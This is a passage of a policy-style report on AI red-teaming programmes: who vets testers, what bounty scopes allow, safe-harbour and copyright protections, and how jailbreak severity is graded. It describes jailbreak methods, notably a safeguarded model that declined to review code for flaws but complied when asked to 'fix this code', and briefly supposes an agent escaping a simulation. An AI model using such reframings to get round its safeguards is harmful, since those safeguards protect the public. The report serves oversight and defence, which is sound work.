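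Developers reply, with some justification, that testers must be trusted because they need access to dangerous material. Anthropic's questions indicate what its specialists consider harmful in biology, and a successful tester gets detailed answers to them. A model without safeguards is even more dangerous, because no one needs a jailbreak to get the answers.

The case for vetting is weaker for an ordinary bounty. Anthropic's testers attack a model with the same protections that its customers face, so a malicious person can already try to break those protections from a customer account. Joining the bounty gives that person free use of the model, access to the question set and a good excuse for hostile prompts. These advantages justify some vetting, but much less than access to a model without safeguards would.

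Testers need to be trusted, but that leaves open who should vet them. A developer knows the material best and will take much of the blame if a tester misuses it, so it has a reasonable claim to a veto. It could still let someone else decide first, and give its reasons whenever it used the veto. That would make it harder for the developer to exclude a critic quietly.

Third parties may not be fully independent of AI developers. Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors of Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest, and Forbes reports that the company's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a published conflict-of-interest policy. The clearinghouse would have a similar problem, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave want participating developers to fund its rewards. But the public Arena is better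 protected than a bounty against bias in choosing testers, because its sponsors don't decide who can enter.

### How strict the check should be

Vetting can exclude people who would have found serious flaws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people apply to a programme and 10 of them are ill-intentioned. A check that rejects 90% of the ill-intentioned applicants and 30% of the well-intentioned ones admits 1 ill-intentioned applicant and 693 well-intentioned ones. If 20 of the well-intentioned applicants could have found a serious flaw, and the check rejects them at the same rate as the others, the programme loses about 6 of them. The table adds a stricter check, which rejects 99% of the ill-intentioned applicants and 60% of the well-intentioned ones.

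| Check | Ill-intentioned applicants admitted | Sound applicants admitted | Admitted testers who could find a serious flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 990 | 20 |
| Moderate | 1 | 693 | 14 |
| Strict | 0.1 on average | 396 | 8 |

The moderate check keeps out 9 ill-intentioned people but also 6 capable testers. Let *H* be the expected extra harm from giving one ill-intentioned person access, and *V* the value of one capable tester. Ignoring the cost of running it, the check is worthwhile if 9*H* is greater than 6*V*, which means *H* must be more than two-thirds of *V*. The strict check keeps out, on average, only 0.9 more ill-intentioned people than the moderate one, and it excludes another 6 capable testers. Switching to it is worthwhile only if *H* is more than about 6.7 times *V*, a threshold ten times as high.

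*H* should count only the harm that access adds to what an attacker could already do. It is probably close to zero on the public Arena, where the models keep their safeguards and the attacks take place in simulated environments. A check there would lose capable testers and prevent almost no harm. The same is true of a channel that only receives reports. For example, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an unpaid Anthropic programme for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit to the programme without an NDA. A confidential set of biology questions adds more risk and may justify the moderate check. For a model without safeguards that could help someone make a biological weapon, *H* may be so large that the strict check is right even though it loses 12 of the 20.

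The loss could also be larger than the figure in the table, because a form that asks about affiliation and experience probably rejects some kinds of capable applicants more often than others. Suppose 5 of the 20 resemble the Melbourne lawyer, with talent but no relevant background, and the moderate check rejects all 5 and 30% of the other 15. The programme then loses 9 or 10 capable testers instead of 6, including the ones most likely to try something unusual. Developers could reduce this loss by accepting a good Arena record as evidence of experience.

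Based on the same numbers, shared accreditation could shut out more sound applicants. If two developers each run the moderate check and their mistakes are independent, a sound applicant who tries both has a 9% chance of being rejected by both, while an ill-intentioned one has a 19% chance of being accepted by at least one. If both developers rely on a single accreditor with the same error rates, the ill-intentioned applicant's chance of acceptance falls to 10%, but the sound applicant's chance of being shut out by both rises to 30%. In practice, separate checks would tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller.

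Of the 306 applicants whom the moderate check rejects, 297 are harmless, so a rejection is very little evidence of bad intent. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes a right of appeal for researchers whose work a company suspends. An accreditor would also need to offer rejected applicants an appeal if its refusal shut them out of every programme at once.

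## What testers may attack, and what protects them from bans and lawsuits

Testers in a programme may attack only what its rules, known as the scope, allow. The scope lists the products they may attack, the kinds of flaw the developer wants to hear about and the methods the developer forbids. An attack outside the scope usually breaks the developer's terms of service, so the developer can close the tester's account and, in some circumstances, sue.

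### What two kinds of bounty permit

OpenAI defines the scope of its public safety bounty by what goes wrong. The bounty covers reliably hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, and OpenAI agents that perform forbidden actions on the company's own website at scale or cause other plausible and material harm. Testers can also report ways to bypass OpenAI's account controls, such as bans and defences against automation.

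A tester who reports a way to evade a ban may earn a reward, even though an ordinary user who evades one is breaking the rules. But OpenAI can't give permission to attack anyone else's servers, so anyone who tests the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, has to comply with the terms of service of any other company involved.

The biology bounties avoid most arguments about what counts as harmful because the developer settles that in advance with a fixed set of questions. Testers don't have to show that anybody could act on the answers. But OpenAI leaves jailbreaks to private campaigns on particular harms, which creates a gap between the two kinds of bounty. If a tester found a reliable jailbreak for chemical weapons while no campaign covered them, OpenAI would at best consider it case by case.

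### What 264 AI vendors accept

Other companies exclude jailbreaks. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for vulnerability reporting policies at 264 companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from product lists by Gartner, a technology research firm, and searched bounty platforms, company websites and search engines. They found 168 policies, of which 48 mentioned AI flaws. To check their classification of the AI passages, two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team also traced changes to the policies up to August 2025.

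The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 of the companies, or 36%. Among companies that make models, only 8% had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of the whole sample. The table shows how many times policies placed some common flaws in or out of scope.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
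| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept reports of AI flaws that resemble ordinary security failures or threaten their own property, but they are much less willing to hear about harmful or false answers. The numbers are small, though, and vendors whose policies don't mention AI may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has such a policy and has patched a prompt injection flaw. The researchers also couldn't examine private programmes, which is where OpenAI pays for jailbreaks.

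Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 publicly reported incidents involving the same vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, which probably inflates the share of misinformation.

Eight vendors justified their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said testers couldn't reproduce it reliably. Google excluded jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. It does take reports of abuse through a separate programme, because it considers many abuse risks inherent to its products' features. OpenAI has similarly argued that problems with a model aren't standalone vulnerabilities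 that it can fix directly.

Piao and colleagues respond that such statements suggest vendors are selling products they acknowledge they can never fix, at least not directly. They contrast this with Anthropic, which expanded its bounty to cover jailbreaks because it believed safeguards would improve with time and attention.

Google's first reason is convincing for rude language, which only the person who asked for it sees, but not for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, because the victims are outside the session. The second reason shows only that no bounty will make a model impossible to jailbreak. A developer can still block a particular technique once it knows about it, or delay a model that proves too easy to break. A better argument for Google would be that an open invitation to submit any jailbreak would probably bring in more reports than a company could usefully act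 on. Anthropic keeps the number down by paying only for universal jailbreaks on severe harms, and still learns about the worst jailbreaks.

### The conditions of a test

Programmes also differ in what they give a tester to attack. Because Anthropic's biology testers face the same classifiers and other protections as its customers, a successful attack would probably work on the real product too. But a failed attack reveals little. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* says that an outsider can't easily tell whether a filter caught the question, the model declined to answer or the interface cut the answer short. A developer may also change the model midway through a study.

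Testers can avoid these problems by working on models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama series. Nobody can suspend a tester's account for attacking a copy that runs on the tester's own computer. But the results may not apply to a hosted product, because the hosting company can add its own filters.

Agents need different conditions because a successful attack makes them take actions. In the simulated environments of Gray Swan's Arena, a hijacked agent can't harm a real user. The Arena's rule that a person must operate each agent is a sensible addition, since an agent might find a way out of the simulation.

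Elsewhere the conditions can be vague. Piao and colleagues quote a policy that prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems" (large language model systems). A cautious tester might think this forbids the attack itself. But five of the vendors most open to AI reports publish testing guides, and the travel company Skyscanner supplies an example query for testing its AI for bias.

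### The risks outside a programme

Many people test AI systems without joining a programme, sometimes because none covers the flaw they're interested in. When *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* appeared in March 2024, jailbreaking and similar tests broke the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney, among others.

The likeliest penalty is the loss of an account. The paper's authors knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending the most people. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check how justified the suspensions were. The one case they describe is that of an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or explanation.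 (The artist, Reid Southen, is one of the paper's authors.)

Repeated suspensions without refunds can quickly cost hundreds of dollars, and banned users can't easily return, because companies may also block their credit cards and email addresses. Researchers who use the same models for other work have more to lose. According to the paper, some may therefore choose milder attacks or put off the research. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had decided to do such research anyway, so it leaves out anyone too worried to start and may understate the problem.

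Lawsuits are a more remote risk than bans. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. A developer could argue that a tester who uses a model in a forbidden way has exceeded their authorisation, although the legal analysis is complicated for attacks on AI models.

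Their examples of legal threats against researchers come mainly from computer security and social media. They also cite a generative AI case in which The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI tried to have the suit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Midjourney warned users in its terms that it would "come find You and collect that money" if they cost the company money by knowingly infringing copyright.

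### The 2024 copyright petition

A tester might also worry about section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. Those works can include software. Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. Security researchers have one, and in 2024 nobody opposed its renewal, according to the Federal Register (2024). But AI researchers weren't sure that an exemption for security research would protect someone who got a chatbot to produce racist text.

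Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI models. The bounty company HackerOne and other supporters wanted it to cover more kinds of harmful output, including sexual imagery and copyright infringement. The computer crime section of the Department of Justice and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of AI safety research.

Groups representing software companies and copyright owners objected that the exemption was too broad. The organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that it could extend to disc players, since manufacturers were adding AI to them. The opponents also argued that the platforms' terms of use, rather than section 1201, prevented the research, and that an exemption wouldn't change those terms.

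Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, largely agreed with this last argument. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she called the research socially important and found that it probably didn't infringe copyright. But she recommended refusing the exemption because she found that section 1201 didn't prevent the conduct the supporters described.

The supporters had named three kinds of barrier, including account requirements and rate limits, which restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers who open a new account after a ban still log in with valid credentials, and most district courts have held that misusing valid credentials isn't circumvention. Researchers typically deal with rate limits by pausing between requests, which Perlmutter considered closer to compliance than to evasion.

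The remaining barrier was the safeguards. Perlmutter found that filters and refusal training don't control access as the law requires, because a nearly infinite variety of prompts gets through them without a password or similar. A jailbreak prompt may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but she saw no evidence that the system processes it differently from other prompts. She thought the closest thing to traditional circumvention was adding a string of seemingly random text to the end of a prompt, but she doubted that even this would qualify.

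The Librarian of Congress adopted the Register of Copyrights' recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the refusal to exempt AI security research was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported.

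The researchers lost, but Perlmutter's reasoning helps testers. If jailbreak prompts don't circumvent an access control, a developer has no claim under section 1201 against the people who write them. A court could disagree, especially since she had limited evidence. Her reasoning also doesn't protect anyone who hacks a login system, which could violate section 1201 and other laws. She suggested that Congress might want to act, and invited researchers to try again at the next triennial review if they could show that section 1201 was hindering them.

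### A promise from the developer

If terms of service are the main obstacle, developers can remove it themselves. Seven months before the refusal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposed that they do so. Perlmutter cited the paper in support of her conclusion because it concedes that legal protection alone wouldn't prevent suspensions. The paper therefore asks developers to make a technical promise as well as a legal one.

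Under the legal promise, a company wouldn't sue or threaten anyone whose good-faith research followed its disclosure policy. It would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, give up any claim under the DMCA and waive the parts of its terms that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

The technical promise protects testers' accounts. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers, and it would reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake. It would also agree not to limit research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

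The paper outlines a registration system to make this workable. Before starting, researchers would submit their names, affiliations, topics and timetable, along with the API keys that identify their requests to the model. When the company's monitoring flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration. If they found none, they could suspend it. Otherwise they would check whether the account belonged to a recognised institution, whether the forbidden requests fitted the stated topic and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure policy. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a time limit of perhaps 30 days.

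In return, researchers would attack only systems in scope, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. They would have to avoid disrupting the service or destroying data. If an attack exposed other people's information, they would have to stop at once, report it and delete every copy.

The paper's most important condition for the legal promise is that the company must not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. Such a promise does little to protect a researcher who is about to publish embarrassing results, because the company could decide afterwards that the promise had never applied. The paper instead proposes judging researchers' conduct after the event against the published rules, in court if necessary.

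The authors also surveyed the policies of seven developers in early 2024 and found that none offered comprehensive protection.

| Developer | Protection for outside research | Appeal against enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, with good faith at the company's sole discretion | None found |
| Meta | Some security and privacy flaws in Llama 2, with good faith at the company's sole discretion | None found |
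| Cohere | No safe harbour, but its policy allowed adversarial attacks if testers reported harmful results immediately | None found |
| Google | None found | None found |
| Inflection | None found | Yes |
| Midjourney | None found | Yes |

OpenAI extended its promise of protection to academic safety research after reading an early draft of the paper, but the paper still described the promise's scope as unclear. Some of these policies may have changed since. In a later, less detailed study by Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws had some kind of safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the rest. Such a clause may still cover only conventional security research.

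### HackerOne's standard promise

In June 2024, three of the researchers addressed American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). They argued that Congress already encouraged companies to protect security research but that AI safety research had no such support. HackerOne later listed their proposal among the recommendations behind its own framework.

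HackerOne (2026) announced that framework in January as a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. Adopters treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over authorised work.

HackerOne adds in its customer guidance that an organisation shouldn't decide by itself whether research was in good faith. If it and the researcher can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards. The organisation also can't withdraw the protection retroactively. These terms address much of the 2024 paper's complaint about sole discretion, but they don't provide an independent person to settle disputes.

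The framework offers less protection against account bans. Neither the announcement nor the guidance mentions suspensions, so a researcher who is safe from a lawsuit might still lose access to the model. Adopting the promise doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company could display HackerOne's badge while excluding its chatbot from its bounty.

MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* presents a more enthusiastic view from the analyst Rob Enderle. He argues that older frameworks suit flaws that are either present or absent, whereas an AI flaw might be an unintended bias or a way around a safety feature. He also expects the new framework to shield security firms from much of the liability if something goes wrong. That seems too optimistic, since an organization that adopts it can promise only to take no action itself and to support a researcher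 if others do.

It isn't clear which AI developers have adopted the promise. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any adopters. New programmes on the platform get HackerOne's older promise for conventional security research by default, but must opt in to the AI one. So the clearest commitments by named developers are still OpenAI's protection for academic safety research and Cohere's permission for adversarial attacks, both described in the 2024 survey.

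### Whether a safe harbour would protect misusers

Developers might worry that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. The 2024 paper responds that protection depends on what people do, and that nobody who broke the law or the disclosure policy would qualify. It draws on an earlier proposal for social media research, which argued that such a safe harbour would not increase misuse. The paper also acknowledges that others may disagree and that the question needs more empirical study.

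Their answer is persuasive for the legal promise. The threat of a lawsuit over terms of service is unlikely to deter a person who wants to make a biological weapon. If they extract the instructions and never report the flaw, the promise doesn't protect them.

The technical promise is riskier because suspending an account can stop an attack while it's happening. The company can't take back answers the model has already given, even if it later decides the user acted in bad faith. If staff hesitate to suspend an account because it's registered for research, someone misusing it may get a few more answers. Someone careful might also report a minor flaw to look genuine while keeping a serious one secret.

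The paper's safeguards reduce this risk. A company could still suspend a registered account if it had concerns, and then contact the researcher's institution. The paper also proposes that universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers, in which case those organisations would be responsible for any misuse of their API keys. Someone planning misuse would therefore have to deceive an institution as well as the developer, and would probably delay suspension only briefly.

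The harm from such a delay depends on the subject. Taking a week to suspend a fraudulent account would do almost no harm in research on bias, but in biology a single detailed answer might be dangerous. A developer could reasonably protect accounts for most kinds of research while limiting the most dangerous biology questions to vetted testers in a bounty program.

### What no developer can promise

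A developer can give up its own legal claims but not anybody else's. This matters most for agents, which often use other companies' websites and tools, but also for applications built on another company's model. Piao and colleagues point out that researchers may not know which model an application uses, or who should receive the report. HackerOne's promise covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a tester who attacks such an application might have permission from its maker but not from the company behind the model.

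GitHub, which hosts software code, has a partial solution. Before it passes the substance of a report to an affected third party, it notifies the researcher and gets the third party to commit to not taking legal action. It shares the researcher's name or contact details only with written permission. This protects the researcher unless the third party learns of the attack some other way.

Developers can't promise immunity from prosecution either. In some jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly get a model to produce certain content, especially images and video, even for a test. Violating the CFAA can also be a crime, as can violating section 1201 wilfully and for "private financial gain". A bounty is a financial gain, so a paid tester has particular reason to stay within the scope. Section 1201 defines circumvention as something done without the copyright owner's authority, and a tester with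 permission has that authority.

GitHub promises not to report good-faith violations of its policy to law enforcement, but prosecutors may hear about them from someone else. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged". According to the 2024 paper, a guarantee might have to come from legislation. The department's definition of good-faith security research refers to security flaws and vulnerabilities, so it is uncertain whether the policy would protect someone who tests a model for bias.

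The paper bases its proposal on American law and predicts that other countries' requirements will differ substantially. A tester in Melbourne would still have to consider Australian law, even if an American developer had promised not to sue under the CFAA.

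## How the severity of a finding is graded

When a tester reports a working attack, someone has to judge how dangerous it is. That judgement largely determines what the tester earns, how quickly the developer responds and whether anyone outside the company hears about the problem. A developer may leave a dangerous jailbreak open for weeks if it grades the severity too low, or block thousands of harmless requests to stop a minor attack if it grades too high.

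Software companies share a rough standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. AI companies had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks in June 2026, when a disagreement over one jailbreak took Anthropic's newest models offline for almost three weeks.

### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

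Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the US government that its researchers had got past those safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government had never used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

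The government's account comes mostly from unnamed people. Sources told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An official said the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have imposed the controls if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials before President Trump approved the decision. Amazon declined to discuss the details.

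Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. Someone at the company told Axios that the government had given it 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company also said it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the directive and concluded that other public models could do the same.

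Two weeks later, Anthropic added that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found the same vulnerabilities when it tested them. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security, provided a partial outside check of the Amazon report. Anthropic had asked her to review it, according to Fortune (2026). She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual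 steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work rather than a bypass, and thinks nobody could remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

Her account supports Anthropic's description of what the researchers asked for and got. She agrees that other capable models can do the same, but she doesn't describe repeating Anthropic's tests on them. Other security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but she says they hadn't read the paper, so their signatures aren't evidence about what it contained.

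The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested Fable's safeguards, both before and after Anthropic strengthened them. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong", but the researchers were judging the safeguards as a whole, not Amazon's finding. When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as CyberScoop reported. This didn't settle whether the original alarm was justified.

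The administration and Anthropic may have been grading different things. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they didn't reach Mythos's level. That reasoning judges the model behind the safeguards, whereas Anthropic was judging what the technique had got out of the model. The administration's view is understandable if a small gap in the safeguards is likely to lead to a larger one. But it doesn't distinguish a trivial bypass from a serious one, and Anthropic thinks it's probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

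Anthropic considered the finding minor but retrained a classifier to block the technique, a much more urgent response than its own grade required.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale within days of access returning on 1 July. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders choose a level by scoring the jailbreak on four axes.

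| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output matches a security expert's work or greatly speeds it up | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
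| Discoverability | It is public, or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

Capability gain depends on how much the output would help someone who already knows how to attack computers, while ease of weaponization depends on how good that person has to be at manipulating a language model. A jailbreak that takes days of careful prompting but produces expert-level attacks would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output reduces capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the results that work.

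If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. The grader can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response on its own, a flaw that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other open findings.

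This prevents a developer from calculating an embarrassing grade and then arguing for a lower one. But the developer still chooses the scores, and a zero for capability gain makes the others irrelevant. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would get that zero, even though the prompt is three words long and widely known. A grader who thought Fable's help was slightly better than a rival's could score the finding 1 instead, and the publicity would then raise the total. The grade depends heavily on Anthropic's own comparison of the models.

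Keeping a technique secret lowers its discoverability score. This makes sense as a measure of risk, since criminals can't use a technique they don't know about, but it means that testers who report privately lower the grade of their own finding. Anthropic's new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks is unpaid, so its testers don't lose money as a result. A bounty that used the scale to set rewards would have to leave out discoverability to avoid paying testers less for reporting privately.

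The draft also has no axis for whether anyone is already using a jailbreak to cause harm. Anthropic says it would start deploying preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that criminals are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. A grader who learned of such an attack might have to use discretion to assign the right level.

### How Log4Shell falls to zero

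Capability gain depends on which tools exist at the time of grading. Anthropic illustrates this with three scenarios in which somebody jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability, made public in December 2021, in the widely used logging software Log4j. Two of the scenarios take place in that month, on the assumption that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. The third takes place today.

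| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because nothing else can find the vulnerability | Zero, because every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | Zero if the technique finds only Log4Shell, higher if it finds others | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Depends on how much skill and effort the prompting takes | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Zero if a trusted tester keeps the technique secret, full marks if it is public | Not scored |
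| Level | At least the level that the total gives | CJS-0 |

Suppose a tester in 2021 had found a difficult technique that worked only on Log4Shell and reported it privately. It would score zero for breadth and discoverability and low for ease of weaponization, so nearly all of its total would come from capability gain. But Anthropic lets graders raise the level for a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Log4Shell fitted that description, so a grader could have raised the finding as far as critical. The same technique would be graded CJS-0 today, even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed.

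*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two more of Anthropic's examples, one from each end of the scale. A public prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a model reproducing a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

Every severity grade needs a date because the baseline it is measured against changes. If a tester submits a jailbreak on Monday and another company releases a model on Wednesday that gives the same help freely, the finding's grade could drop to zero before anyone has assessed it. Graders could avoid this by using the baseline from the day the finding was submitted.

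When a jailbreak is graded against the help attackers can already get elsewhere, one company's weak safeguards can also lower the grades of jailbreaks of other companies' models. This is reasonable for a single finding, since an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from a difficult jailbreak. But if several developers each dismiss a jailbreak because the others' models are no safer, none of them has a reason to fix its own model.

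### The axes proposed by CNAS

When CNAS published its analysis on 26 June, Fable was still offline, and CNAS called the severity of the jailbreak "contested". It wants the US government to assess jailbreaks itself, on four axes that only partly match Anthropic's. Universality is the range of prompts and subjects on which a jailbreak works. Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task by an agent. Unlocks are the dangerous things a user can get from the model with the jailbreak. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

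CNAS doesn't propose a formula for combining its axes, so they can't produce a definite ranking. Graders using the two scales could still reach different conclusions. The clearest case is a public prompt that works on every subject, even in long tasks by agents, but gives only help that people can already get elsewhere. Anthropic's scale grades it CJS-0 because it adds no capability, regardless of the other factors. On the CNAS axes, it would score low for unlocks but as high as possible on the other three, and an official might reasonably treat it as urgent.

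CNAS's universality axis also covers more than Anthropic's breadth, which counts only different kinds of cyberattack. If a technique unlocked one simple hacking task and a range of answers about biological weapons, most of the danger would count towards universality but not on Anthropic's cyber scale. Anthropic chose to grade cyber jailbreaks separately, which makes its definitions more precise but means someone else has to notice that a technique works on other subjects.

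Anthropic's scale has no direct counterpart to depth. A jailbreak that lasts for one answer may produce a useful fragment of code, while one that lasts through a long task may let an agent carry out much of an attack by itself. A CJS grader could account for some of that difference when scoring capability gain or ease of weaponization, but wouldn't have to. The distinction matters because testers can deepen a jailbreak after finding it. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable for single exchanges within hours, then took days to extend the technique to longer agent tasks.

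Anthropic's scale is more precise about effort than the CNAS proposal. A technique that anyone can copy but that works once in a hundred attempts would score high on diffusion under the CNAS proposal, but Anthropic would lower its score because it needs so many retries.

### Towards a shared standard

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the Forum's members. The framework has four axes, which closely resemble Anthropic's: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Like Anthropic's, it covers only cybersecurity.

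Each axis runs from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. A jailbreak scores three for capability gain if it makes the model about as useful for cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. It scores three for scope if it works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, and the Forum wants companies to handle such findings under their ordinary policies and security ratings.

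The Forum treats capability gain as the most important axis and uses it to limit the effect of the others in both directions. Simply adding the scores would rank a public, easy and very broad jailbreak with a capability gain of 1 (10 out of 12) far above a secret, difficult and narrow one that gave an attacker everything the model could do (3 out of 12). Anthropic's draft has a similar weakness because it adds its scores, although a grader can use discretion to raise the narrow jailbreak's rating.

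The Forum's framework is not yet in force. It was open for comments until 21 December, and the Forum advised against relying on it in the meantime.

Even a finished scale would not account for where a jailbroken model is used. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares a customer service chatbot with a model that can act freely inside a company's main systems. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in the second. CVSS has the same limitation, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using it to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. The newsletter cites research in which choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone did no better than choosing at random.

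That experience is a good reason not to treat a jailbreak's grade as a complete measure of risk. It is a weaker argument against grading at all, because a developer has to decide how to respond to a technique before it knows how every customer uses the model. The developer could grade the technique, and customers could then judge how much risk it poses to their own systems.

### Grading answers about biology

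Biology bounties grade a jailbreak mostly by the answers it gets to a fixed set of questions. Anthropic grades these answers for detail and accuracy, using an internal rubric. It considers only jailbreaks that reveal "substantial amounts" of harmful information, and it alone decides what counts as substantial. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that testers in OpenAI's biology bounty can't see the rubric either.

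Accuracy is important because a model may still give bad advice after a tester bypasses its safeguards. A long, confident answer with a serious mistake might be useless to an attacker.

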